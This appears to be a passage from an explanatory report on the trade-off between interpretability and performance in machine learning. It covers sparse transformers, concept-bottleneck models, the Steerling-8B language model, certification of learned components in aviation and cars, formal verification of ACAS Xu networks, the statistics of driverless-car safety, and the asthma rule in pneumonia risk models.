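One could try to teach the reader instead of simplifying the explanation. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with the chess program AlphaZero in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. They wanted to know whether the program had ideas that the best human players lacked, and whether those players could learn them.

The researchers looked for directions in the network's internal activity that distinguish the line of play AlphaZero prefers from worse alternatives. Among these directions, they chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute entries, to keep it simple. They then applied two filters to the resulting concepts. A concept had to contain information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones. It also had to be teachable, meaning that another AI player without the concept did better at related positions after learning from examples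 of it.

For each surviving concept, the researchers chose chess positions that illustrate it and gave them to four top grandmasters as puzzles. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions with the same concept, without any verbal explanation, and then tried new puzzles. In one position where most players would capture a pawn with the rook on the king's side, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move that prepares to regroup its pieces on the other side of the board.

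All four grandmasters chose AlphaZero's moves more often after the lessons, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans. So people can learn at least some of what makes a superhuman system strong. But the study only compared four players' scores before and after the lessons, so practice could account for part of the gain. It also filtered out concepts that another program could not learn from examples, so it does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The players remained far weaker than AlphaZero, and they could predict its moves better only in certain positions, not in general.

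The players also learned a skill, which is not quite the same as an explanation. A grandmaster can win with an idea that is hard to put into words, but a scientist has to justify a result to colleagues. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises an excerpt from a book by the journalist Grace Huckins that makes this point, and adds that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles.

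Mario Krenn, a researcher at the University of Tübingen who works on AI for physics, expects that computers will soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can't understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", because the purpose of physics is to understand things from first principles. A correct prediction that nobody can explain would satisfy an engineer, but Krenn would consider it a failure for physics. He doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, and suggests that new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into pieces small enough for people to follow.

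## Training models to be understandable, and what it costs

The methods for tracing computations all start with a network already trained only to predict. Developers can instead train a network to be easier to understand. Researchers can test directly whether this makes its predictions worse by training one network with a restriction meant to make it understandable and another without it, then comparing their losses.

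### Networks that keep one weight in a thousand

In an ordinary transformer, every neuron can read from and write to every number in the residual stream, so a single concept can be spread over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe an attempt at OpenAI to prevent this by cutting connections. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. Each network starts with all its weights in use, and the number of nonzero weights falls gradually over the first half of training. The sparsest networks keep about one weight in 1,000.

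The researchers then wrote 20 small tasks with two possible answers each. One task is to decide whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark, and another is to decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. For each task, an algorithm searches for the smallest part of the network that can do it. The algorithm learns which nodes to switch off, where a node is a neuron or a single number that a layer reads or writes, by balancing errors on the task against the number of nodes left on. A node that is off stays at its average value over all the training text, so it can't respond to the prompt. This test is stricter than the test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the averages came from sentences of the same kind.

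Gao and colleagues measure interpretability by counting the edges, or nonzero weights, that connect the remaining nodes. Explaining a behaviour completely means explaining every edge, which a person can do when there are few. By this measure, the circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense network with the same loss. Removing only a task's circuit badly damaged performance on that task, so the network was using it.

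The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron is positive for both single and double opening quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head attends to positions where the first neuron is active and copies the second neuron's value from them. Suppose, with simplified values, that a quotation opens with a single mark. The first neuron outputs 1 at that mark and 0 everywhere else, so the head attends to the mark. The second neuron outputs −1 there, and the head copies this value to the end of the text, where it makes a single closing mark more likely. The circuit's neurons and attention channels have only 41 connections, including the nine that this task uses, so a person could hope to learn everything they do.

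Understanding the bracket circuit let the researchers predict mistakes. The network detects each opening bracket, averages the detector's output over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02, which is lower than the 0.1 from a single bracket in 10 tokens. They therefore expected the network to mistake a long nested list for a simple one, and it did. Dense networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

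These three circuits are the best cases, though, because Gao and colleagues chose them for looking simple. Studying each one by hand took about a day. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the parts that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217. They also found it much harder to keep a circuit working when the other nodes were set to values from random text instead of their average values.

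### How sparsity affects the loss

The experiments varied several things besides the number of weights:

| Change | Loss | Circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Keep fewer weights in a network of the same size | Worse | Smaller |
| Widen the network but keep the same number of nonzero weights | Better | Smaller |
| Train on more text | Better | Usually larger |

The first row shows the trade-off that the claim predicts. The second shows that a bigger network can improve the whole trade-off. Widening the network gives training more weights to choose from, and each neuron ends up with fewer. The choice of which weights to keep also stores information. Recording it takes about 4.7 bits per kept weight if one in ten is kept, and 11.4 bits if one in 1,000 is.

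The last row is less encouraging. When only the amount of training changed and the network's design stayed the same, better predictions came with larger circuits. With more training, the network may learn exceptions and refinements that a simple circuit leaves out, but the experiments do not establish the reason.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense networks of similar ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that chips process scattered weights more slowly than solid blocks of numbers. An H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks, but only about 60 trillion otherwise. The training method also calculates updates for all the weights, including those it then sets to zero, and it leaves many neurons that never respond. The researchers expect large improvements,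 but they argue that sparse networks can never be as efficient as dense ones.

With a fixed budget, a training method that needs more computing to reach the same performance produces a model with less predictive power. If the rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla study held here, a sparse network trained with the same computing as a dense one would have two to three times as much avoidable loss. That would be a large penalty, but more computing could make up for it.

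A large enough sparse network can do whatever a dense one can. For example, engineers could replace a neuron that adds up 1,000 inputs with 111 neurons that add up ten each: 100 to read the inputs, ten to combine the results and one to produce the total. But a network built this way would be just as tangled as the original, with the tangle spread over more neurons. The evidence on whether a very capable network can also have small circuits comes only from small networks. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the networks interpretable. They acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description".

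### Using sparse networks to explain dense ones

Because of this drawback, the researchers also tried using a sparse network to explain a dense one. They trained the sparse network together with a set of bridges, which translate the activity at each layer of one network into activity in the other. The training objective is to reproduce the dense network's predictions even when the computation starts in one network and finishes in the other.

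In one test, the dense network was given text that opened with a double quotation mark. The researchers changed the sparse network's value for the type of quotation mark and sent the change across the bridge to the dense network, which became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both networks had only four layers.

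With bridges, the dense network keeps all its predictive power, but the sparse network becomes a post-hoc explanation, and someone has to check that it is faithful to the dense one. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged networks on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining everything a large model does.

### Whether single weights make sense

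A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but it may do other things elsewhere. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, looked for descriptions of each weight that hold for all the text a model normally processes. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark and this one is a word".

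To pass, a rule had to apply to no more than half of the text. Restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply had to undo no more than 25%. The rule also had to hold up reliably across ten new samples of text.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that passed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse network, trained on code | 15.0% |
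| Sparse network, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense network, same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two networks trained on stories, where sparsity raised the pass rate about sixfold. Some of that increase probably arose because removing one weight from a dense network rarely changes the predictions enough to measure, and an effect lost in noise can't be described. Even in the sparse networks, only about a quarter of the weights with large effects passed. The others may need a longer description, or may do several unrelated things.

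The sparse story network has a dense final step, which turns its internal activity into predictions. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, this design reduces performance less than making the whole network sparse. Developers may therefore be able to limit sparsity to the parts that people most want to understand.

### Predicting through named concepts

Sparse training simplifies a network's connections but leaves people to work out what the parts mean. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose the meanings in advance. A neural network first predicts a list of named concepts from a photograph, such as "hooked bill" or "white underparts", and a simple formula then predicts the species from those concepts alone. Training penalises errors on both:

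loss = error on the answer + α × error on the concepts

Here α sets how much weight the concepts get. A user can see which concepts led to an answer and correct any that are wrong, which may change the answer.

In *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts*, De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues (2026) compared such models with opaque networks on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, 200 species of bird and 10 everyday categories. They repeated the animal and bird tests with most of the concepts missing. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

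| Photographs and concepts | Opaque network | Concept bottleneck | Two formulas and a selector | Bottleneck with side channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals, 85 concepts | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 | 97.6 |
| Animals, 9 concepts | 97.6 | 74.2 | 97.3 | 97.4 |
| Birds, 112 concepts | 81.7 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 81.8 |
| Birds, 22 concepts | 81.3 | 54.6 | 68.4 | 77.7 |
| Everyday categories, 143 concepts | 87.6 | 81.5 | 85.5 | 87.7 |

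Predicting animals through the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy with all 85 concepts, but reduced it by 23 percentage points with nine. Unlike the loss from sparse weights, this loss can't be removed by more data and computing. If wolves and foxes had the same values for all nine concepts, the formula could not distinguish them. Adding concepts would help, but someone has to think of them and find a way to label the pictures.

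For birds, accuracy fell by 13 points even with the full list of concepts. The simplicity of the formula accounts for only about 2 of those points, because a neural network that predicted the species from the same concepts reached only 70.4%. The other 11 points come from reducing the picture to concepts, either because the list omits something useful or because the model gets some concepts wrong.

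De Santis and colleagues recover some of the accuracy by learning several formulas and adding a selector, a network that chooses a formula for each picture. With nine concepts, a second formula raised accuracy on animals from 74.2% to 97.3%. A person can read both formulas, but the researchers acknowledge that the selector is a black box. If it separated wolves from foxes by sending them to different formulas, nobody could read how the model made its most important decision.

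### What side channels carry

The last column of the table shows a more common remedy, a side channel that passes extra, unnamed numbers from the input to the final step alongside the concepts. It recovers nearly all the lost accuracy in most of these tests, but the model may then predict without using the concepts.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how much a model depends on its side channel by replacing the channel's contents with something unrelated to the input and counting how often the prediction stays the same. Models trained only for accuracy depended on the side channel heavily, even when the task was to add two handwritten digits and the concepts were the digits themselves, which contained everything the model needed. Training did not favor the concepts over the side channel, so the models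 used both. Some of their opacity therefore did not improve accuracy.

To discourage use of the side channel, Debot and Marra added a penalty whenever the predictions with and without it disagreed. On the digit task, models with a neural network as the final step then stopped using the side channel and remained highly accurate. On photographs of celebrities, where the concepts leave out useful information, the most accurate model with a linear final step scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. The penalty also moved the largest weights for predicting whether someone is young from unnamed numbers to concepts such as grey hair. Making the model more independent of its side channel would reduce accuracy further.

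On the digit task, linear models were either accurate but wholly dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. Debot and Marra explain this using a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on. No linear formula can compute it from the two inputs alone, but a side channel can supply "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", which the formula only has to add. So a side channel can compensate for an overly simple formula as well as for missing concepts. Requiring a readable formula may move the difficult part of the computation into the side channel's unnamed numbers.

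### A language model with a concept layer

Modeling language takes a far longer list of concepts than classifying birds. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released a language model with 8 billion parameters that makes part of each prediction through named concepts. Guide Labs' announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), reports that the model performs within range of models trained on two to seven times as much data.

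The technical report, by Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explains the design. An automated system labelled more than a trillion tokens of training text with over 33,000 concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine". Just before each prediction, the model rewrites its internal state as a sum:

state = named concepts + unnamed concepts + residual

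The model learns roughly 100,000 unnamed concepts by itself, and the residual is whatever the named and unnamed concepts don't capture. The last step is linear, so the score of every possible token is exactly the sum of the contributions from the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual. If "basil" scored 5.0, for instance, 3.0 might come from the named concept "Mediterranean cuisine", 1.2 from unnamed concepts and 0.8 from the residual. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to any one prediction.

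Madsen and colleagues compared the model with open models of similar size on seven tests before instruction training, which teaches a model to answer requests, and on six afterwards. The scores are average percentages.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Before instruction training | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 | 27.9 |
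| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 | – |
| LLaMA 3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues call this competitive, and before instruction training Steerling-8B scores only about 10% below the average of the other models. But those models date from 2023 to early 2025, and today's leading models are far stronger. LLaDA is the closest in design because it also fills in hidden tokens instead of writing strictly from left to right. It led Steerling-8B by 10 points before instruction training and by 21 afterwards.

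The concept layer may have little to do with that gap. About 70% of LLaDA's lead before instruction training comes from two mathematics tests, and Steerling-8B's main training data contained little mathematics. The researchers also say the training schedule hid too many tokens, which hurt the model's scores on general knowledge tests. Because the models differ in so many ways, comparing them can't show how much of the gap the concept layer causes.

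Madsen and colleagues trained much smaller models with and without the concept layer on the same data. The models with concepts had a slightly higher loss, but the fitted curves move closer together with scale. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes the gap in its summary as a fixed offset that does not grow with scale. For models that write from left to right, the loss falls in proportion to compute to the power of −0.060 without concepts and −0.070 with them. The researchers attribute the difference to the list of concepts, which takes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only about 4% in Steerling-8B. This is good evidence that the gap in loss does not grow over the range they tested.

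It is harder to tell from these runs whether concepts also limit how good a model can get. The researchers estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited data and parameters as 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. Taken literally, these estimates mean that concepts would improve the best possible model, which is hard to believe. The uncertainty ranges overlap, at 1.52 to 1.93 without concepts and 0.49 to 1.59 with them. There is no full-size model without concepts for comparison. The full-size model with concepts had a loss of 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 projected from the small models.

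The residual is the original state minus the concepts, so adding the concepts back to it restores the original state. A model with this design can therefore do anything an ordinary model can. But the residual also lets information bypass the concepts, as a side channel does. In trials of models with about 1 billion parameters, removing the residual reduced their abilities so much that the researchers kept it.

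### What the concept layer explains

After instruction training, named and unnamed concepts together account for 89% of the size of the contributions to Steerling-8B's predictions, so the share that a person can read directly is smaller. An AI judge rated how well the named concepts match the words they promote at an average of 3.8 out of 5. Instruction training also nearly doubled a measure of the overlap between named and unnamed concepts, which makes it harder to attribute an output to one or the other.

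A forum post titled *Steerling-8B* raised a more basic objection: training a model to display labelled concepts might make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no effect on its decisions. The exact sum partly addresses this, because every active concept adds directly to the scores. Madsen and colleagues also strengthened individual concepts while the model was writing. This raised the concept's average presence in the text from 0.03 to 1.07 on a scale from 0 to 2, but made the writing slightly worse. Training the model further to respond to such changes left its average on five tests almost unchanged, at about 52%.

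The sum cannot show why a concept became active, because the concept layer comes after the whole transformer, which is as opaque as any other. A user can see that "Mediterranean cuisine" raised the score of "basil", but not how the model inferred that the text was about Mediterranean cooking or how it planned the recipe. Guide Labs itself describes Steerling-8B as "not a fully transparent model".

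## Learned components in aircraft, cars and medicine

For decades, aviation authorities have required software that people can understand, even if it is too long for one person to read in full. Engineers must be able to trace each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. DO-178C, the standard that American and European regulators accept for airborne software, describes how to do this.

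Suppose one requirement is that the crew must get a warning when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. A programmer writes a condition with two parts, one for the altitude and one for the gear. Three tests show that each part affects the warning: low with the gear up, low with the gear down, and high with the gear up. Only the first should set off the warning. Engineers also record which code the tests run. If a line never runs, a test or a requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

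Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that this method does not work for a trained network. The program that runs a network is a short loop of multiplications and additions. A single test can run all of it, so full coverage no longer shows that the tests were thorough. Everything specific to the task is in the weights, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight implements. Even in a network that OpenAI trained to have very few connections, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found a reliable description for only 15% of the weights.

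Learned components often have no detailed requirement to trace. Engineers train a network to find a runway, for example, because they cannot write down which arrangements of pixels make up one. The training examples take the place of that requirement, so the quality of the data becomes part of the safety argument.

### What regulators ask for instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed a substitute called learning assurance. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA asks for evidence that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the model performs well enough on new data. EASA and Daedalean's *CoDANN II* (2021) sets out the steps. Engineers set requirements, prepare the data and train the model, independently verify the data and the trained model, then install the model on its final hardware and verify it again.

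EASA also calls explainability a key property of any safety-related AI system, but the explanation it asks for depends on the audience. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need details of the model's inner workings, while pilots need information they can use in flight. EASA's stated aim is to open the black box "as much as practicable". According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it expects additional safety measures where developers can't fully explain a model's internal logic.

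The guidance is much stricter about where a network may be used. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. EASA said it would at first accept no learned components at levels A or B, and would accept those trained without labelled examples only at level D. The US Federal Aviation Administration has also started at the lower levels. It agreed with Collins Aerospace on the evidence needed to approve a small level D network that suggests cruising altitudes, which the pilot can ignore. A joint international standard for learned components, still a draft when Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote, covers only levels C and D. Regulators have so far dealt with opacity mainly by restricting networks to functions where a failure would do less harm.

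These limits may loosen. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first detailed rules on trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. Draft guidance that EASA (2026) released in June covers reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no human user present. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) still described the rules as a proposal and wrote that the level of explanation should fit "the safety and operational context".

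For cars, the main document is ISO/PAS 8800, which the International Organization for Standardization published in December 2024. It extends older standards on vehicle electronics to components that use AI. Manufacturers derive safety requirements for the component, manage the data sets as carefully as the code, test for conditions in which the output could be wrong, and monitor the component after release. They then combine the evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An explanation of the network can support that argument, but the document does not require the network to be interpretable.

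The EU's AI Act also requires transparency without requiring readable models. Article 13 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must give the system's purpose, accuracy and known risks and, where applicable, information that helps to explain its output. Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part a system played in certain decisions about them, such as a refusal of credit. This right does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a medical device.

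Most of this is not yet in force. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, the duties will apply from December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and from August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices. Aircraft and cars come under their own laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that officials writing aviation rules need only take the Act's high-risk requirements into account.

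None of these rules requires a complete and exact explanation of a model, so proofs that such explanations cannot be short do not count against the rules. It is harder to judge whether the substitutes they allow are strong enough.

### Proving what a network will never do

The strongest substitute is a mathematical proof that a network has a particular property for every input in some range. The bank's network from the start of the report is small enough to do this by hand. It predicts a risk of 0.6 times the first neuron's output, minus 0.2 times the second's, plus 0.1. Suppose the bank wants to prove that nobody who earns at least as much as they owe gets a predicted risk above 10%. The first neuron computes debt minus income and replaces negative results with zero, so it outputs 0 for all these borrowers. The second neuron can only lower the prediction. The predicted risk is therefore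 at most 0.1 for every such borrower, and the bank can prove this without knowing what the second neuron means.

The same method finds faults. The bank cannot prove that the predicted risk is never negative, because for a borrower whose debt and income are both $30,000, the first neuron outputs 0 and the second outputs 1, so the prediction is −10%.

Each neuron either outputs zero or passes its sum through unchanged. Once we fix which neurons output zero, the network is a linear formula, and a computer can quickly check a property of it. The number of combinations doubles with each neuron, so 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

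*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of neural networks built as a prototype for ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to avoid other aircraft. The system's designers had computed the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was too large for some aircraft hardware. So they trained 45 networks to imitate the table in under 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft, six layers of 50 neurons and about 13,000 weights. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

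Reluplex first ignores the connection between each neuron's input and output, which leaves an easy linear problem. It then repairs the neurons whose values don't match, and handles a neuron's two cases separately only if repeated repairs fail. This avoids checking most of the 2³⁰⁰ combinations.

| Property | Networks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
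| If it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
| If it is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays within a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 |
| If it is far away and much slower, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |

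Each proven property covers a stated range of distances, angles and speeds. Within that range, a proof is better evidence than any number of tests. Checking a network's behaviour is one purpose of interpretability, and the proofs let people do this even though nobody can understand the network's weights.

ACAS Xu is an unusually favourable case, however. Its inputs are quantities such as distance and speed, so an engineer can write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of numbers. The input to a car's camera network is millions of pixel values, and nobody can write "a pedestrian is crossing" as a range of those. Researchers therefore usually prove something narrower about image networks, such as that no slight change in brightness will alter the label of a given photograph, whether or not that label is right.

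Network size is another obstacle. Katz and colleagues showed that checking such properties is NP-complete, so the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Later tools settle most of the ACAS Xu properties in seconds and can handle much larger networks, but they aren't guaranteed to reach an answer. A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to state. A drone's network could satisfy all four properties in the table and still give bad advice when the drone meets two aircraft at once.

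### How many miles show that a car is safe

When nobody can state the property to prove, engineers can instead run the system and count its failures. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. At the time, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven.

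If the cars' true rate is r deaths per mile, the chance of driving N miles without a death is

(1 − r)^N ≈ e^(−rN)

To be 95% confident that the cars are no worse than people, we need a record so good that cars with the human death rate would achieve it at most 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rN) to 0.05 gives

N = ln 20 / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles. Those miles must also be free of deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles.

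Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer if the difference is modest. If the cars' true death rate is 20% lower, human drivers would have about 54.5 deaths over 5 billion miles and the cars about 43.6. The difference of 10.9 is about 1.65 times the typical random variation in the cars' total (√43.6, or 6.6), which is just enough for 95% confidence.

The same formula explains why aviation relies so heavily on traceability. The usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that by testing alone would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. So engineers have to get most of their confidence from understanding the design, which is difficult when a network's weights are unreadable.

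Injuries are far more common than deaths, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reports 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026) gives as 271 million miles. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) gives the reduction as 82%. These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Chance would rarely change a count of 185 by more than about 30, so it can't explain the gap.

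The company made this comparison itself, and it could still be unfair, for example if the estimate for human drivers includes more dangerous roads. But an independent study also found a large difference. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

Waymo's total is almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation, but human drivers at the national rate would have had only about three deaths in 271 million miles, too few for a useful comparison of death rates. The calculation also assumes that the same driver covers every mile, whereas a company that keeps updating its software accumulates some of its miles with versions it no longer uses.

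An average can also hide a dangerous weakness. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three of its cars had entered an active construction closure on Route 101. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and they recurred despite an earlier restriction and corrective steps. The department called this an imminent hazard to public safety. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, adds that a car had also tried to pass a police traffic break. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. Technopolis News reports that the California ban will stay in place until the company shows it has taken effective corrective action.

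The safety record and the hazard can both be real. If 0.1% of miles involved unusual conditions in which the cars crashed 100 times as often as elsewhere, their overall crash rate would rise by only about 10%, and an 82% reduction would become one of about 80%. But anyone working in those conditions would be in danger, and every car running the same software would have the same weakness.

It isn't clear from the published accounts which part of Waymo's software failed, so they aren't evidence that a more interpretable system would have stayed out of the closure. After a correction, engineers can test the closures they know about. If they also knew why the cars repeatedly entered closures, they could judge whether the correction would work at one with different cones, signs or lighting.

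### The pneumonia model and the asthma rule

In medicine, a model can predict accurately and still be dangerous to use. The standard example is a US project from the 1990s that trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived). But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients.

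*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that learned readable rules from patient data. One rule was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide whom to treat at home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had kept them alive.

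The networks had probably learned the same pattern. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they worried that the networks had learned similar patterns that no readable rule had revealed.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with an additive model, an early form of the explainable boosting machine. They applied it to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, and also used it to predict which patients in a much larger data set would be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC for each task.

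| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 | 0.783 |

On these data, the readable model predicted essentially as well as the less readable alternative. The additive model also linked asthma to lower risk, and did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. This time doctors could see each effect and remove it.

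Removing the asthma effect would probably lower the model's score, even though it would make the model safer. Asthmatic patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the effect helped to predict who would survive. Accuracy on held-out records measures how well a model predicts outcomes under the hospitals' existing practice. The project needed to predict what would happen if hospitals changed that practice, which the records could not show directly. Setting the effect to zero would only partly fix the model, because asthmatic patients who stayed at home would presumably face a higher risk than others.

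The case is also a limited argument for readable models. Doctors noticed the asthma rule because they already knew it was wrong. They would not have had that knowledge about a misleading pattern in an obscure blood test. The hospital readmission data had nearly 4,000 features, which meant too many curves for a doctor to examine one by one.

### Whether validated accuracy is enough

Some writers on medicine think that the demand for explanations is misplaced. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex London (2019) accepts that the most powerful methods gain accuracy at the expense of our ability to understand how the model works. But he points out that medicine has never required doctors to know how a treatment works. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew its mechanism, and they still don't know exactly why lithium stabilises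 mood. Plausible theories of disease have often led doctors to use treatments that turned out to be useless or harmful. London would therefore limit each system to tasks for which careful testing has shown it to be accurate and reliable, whether or not anyone can explain it.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *The false hope of current approaches to explainability in health care*, but by looking at the explanations. A heat map over a chest X-ray may highlight part of a lung without showing what the network responded to. The network could have responded to a sign of pneumonia or to something irrelevant, and a doctor who expects pneumonia is likely to assume it was the sign. Ghassemi and colleagues think current methods cannot justify an individual decision and may make people trust a wrong one. They recommend thorough testing in many settings instead. The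 proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that popular attribution methods can do no better than guessing supports their distrust, as do the experiments in which people who saw a model's formula were worse at noticing its errors.

Rudin agrees that explanations of black boxes are unreliable, but concludes that hospitals should use models that don't need them. In *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), she and Radin describe a debate in which the audience had to choose between a human surgeon with a 15% chance of killing the patient and an opaque robot with a 2% chance. Nearly everyone chose the robot. Rudin and Radin object that the choice assumes an accurate robot must be opaque.

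In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz define a trade-off as a hard choice between two goals that cannot both be met. They argue that once people specify where and why they will use a model, those people can either find one that meets both goals or see that one option gives them better knowledge. Their argument holds for the pneumonia records, which present no trade-off by this definition because the readable model was as accurate as the others.

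The asthma rule also shows a weakness in the case for relying on accuracy, because the dangerous model would have passed a test on held-out records. London's standard would still exclude the model if "validated" means tested on the actual task, which was deciding whom to send home. But that would require a trial in which some patients were treated according to the model, and asthmatic patients could die before the problem was found, so reading the model first is cheaper and safer.

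Rudin's reply is weaker for X-rays, because no fully interpretable model comes close to a neural network's accuracy on images. Testing matters most here, and it probably has to be more demanding than drug testing, because a network's input varies with the scanner, the patients and how staff take the image, whereas an aspirin tablet has the same contents in every hospital.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.815 on images from a third. Networks could also tell almost perfectly which system an image came from. Pneumonia was far more common in one system's images (34%) than in the other's (1%), so recognising the source would help a network predict the disease. Studying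 what networks could detect in the images thus suggested a cause for the loss of accuracy at the third system.

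## Safety evidence for general-purpose AI models

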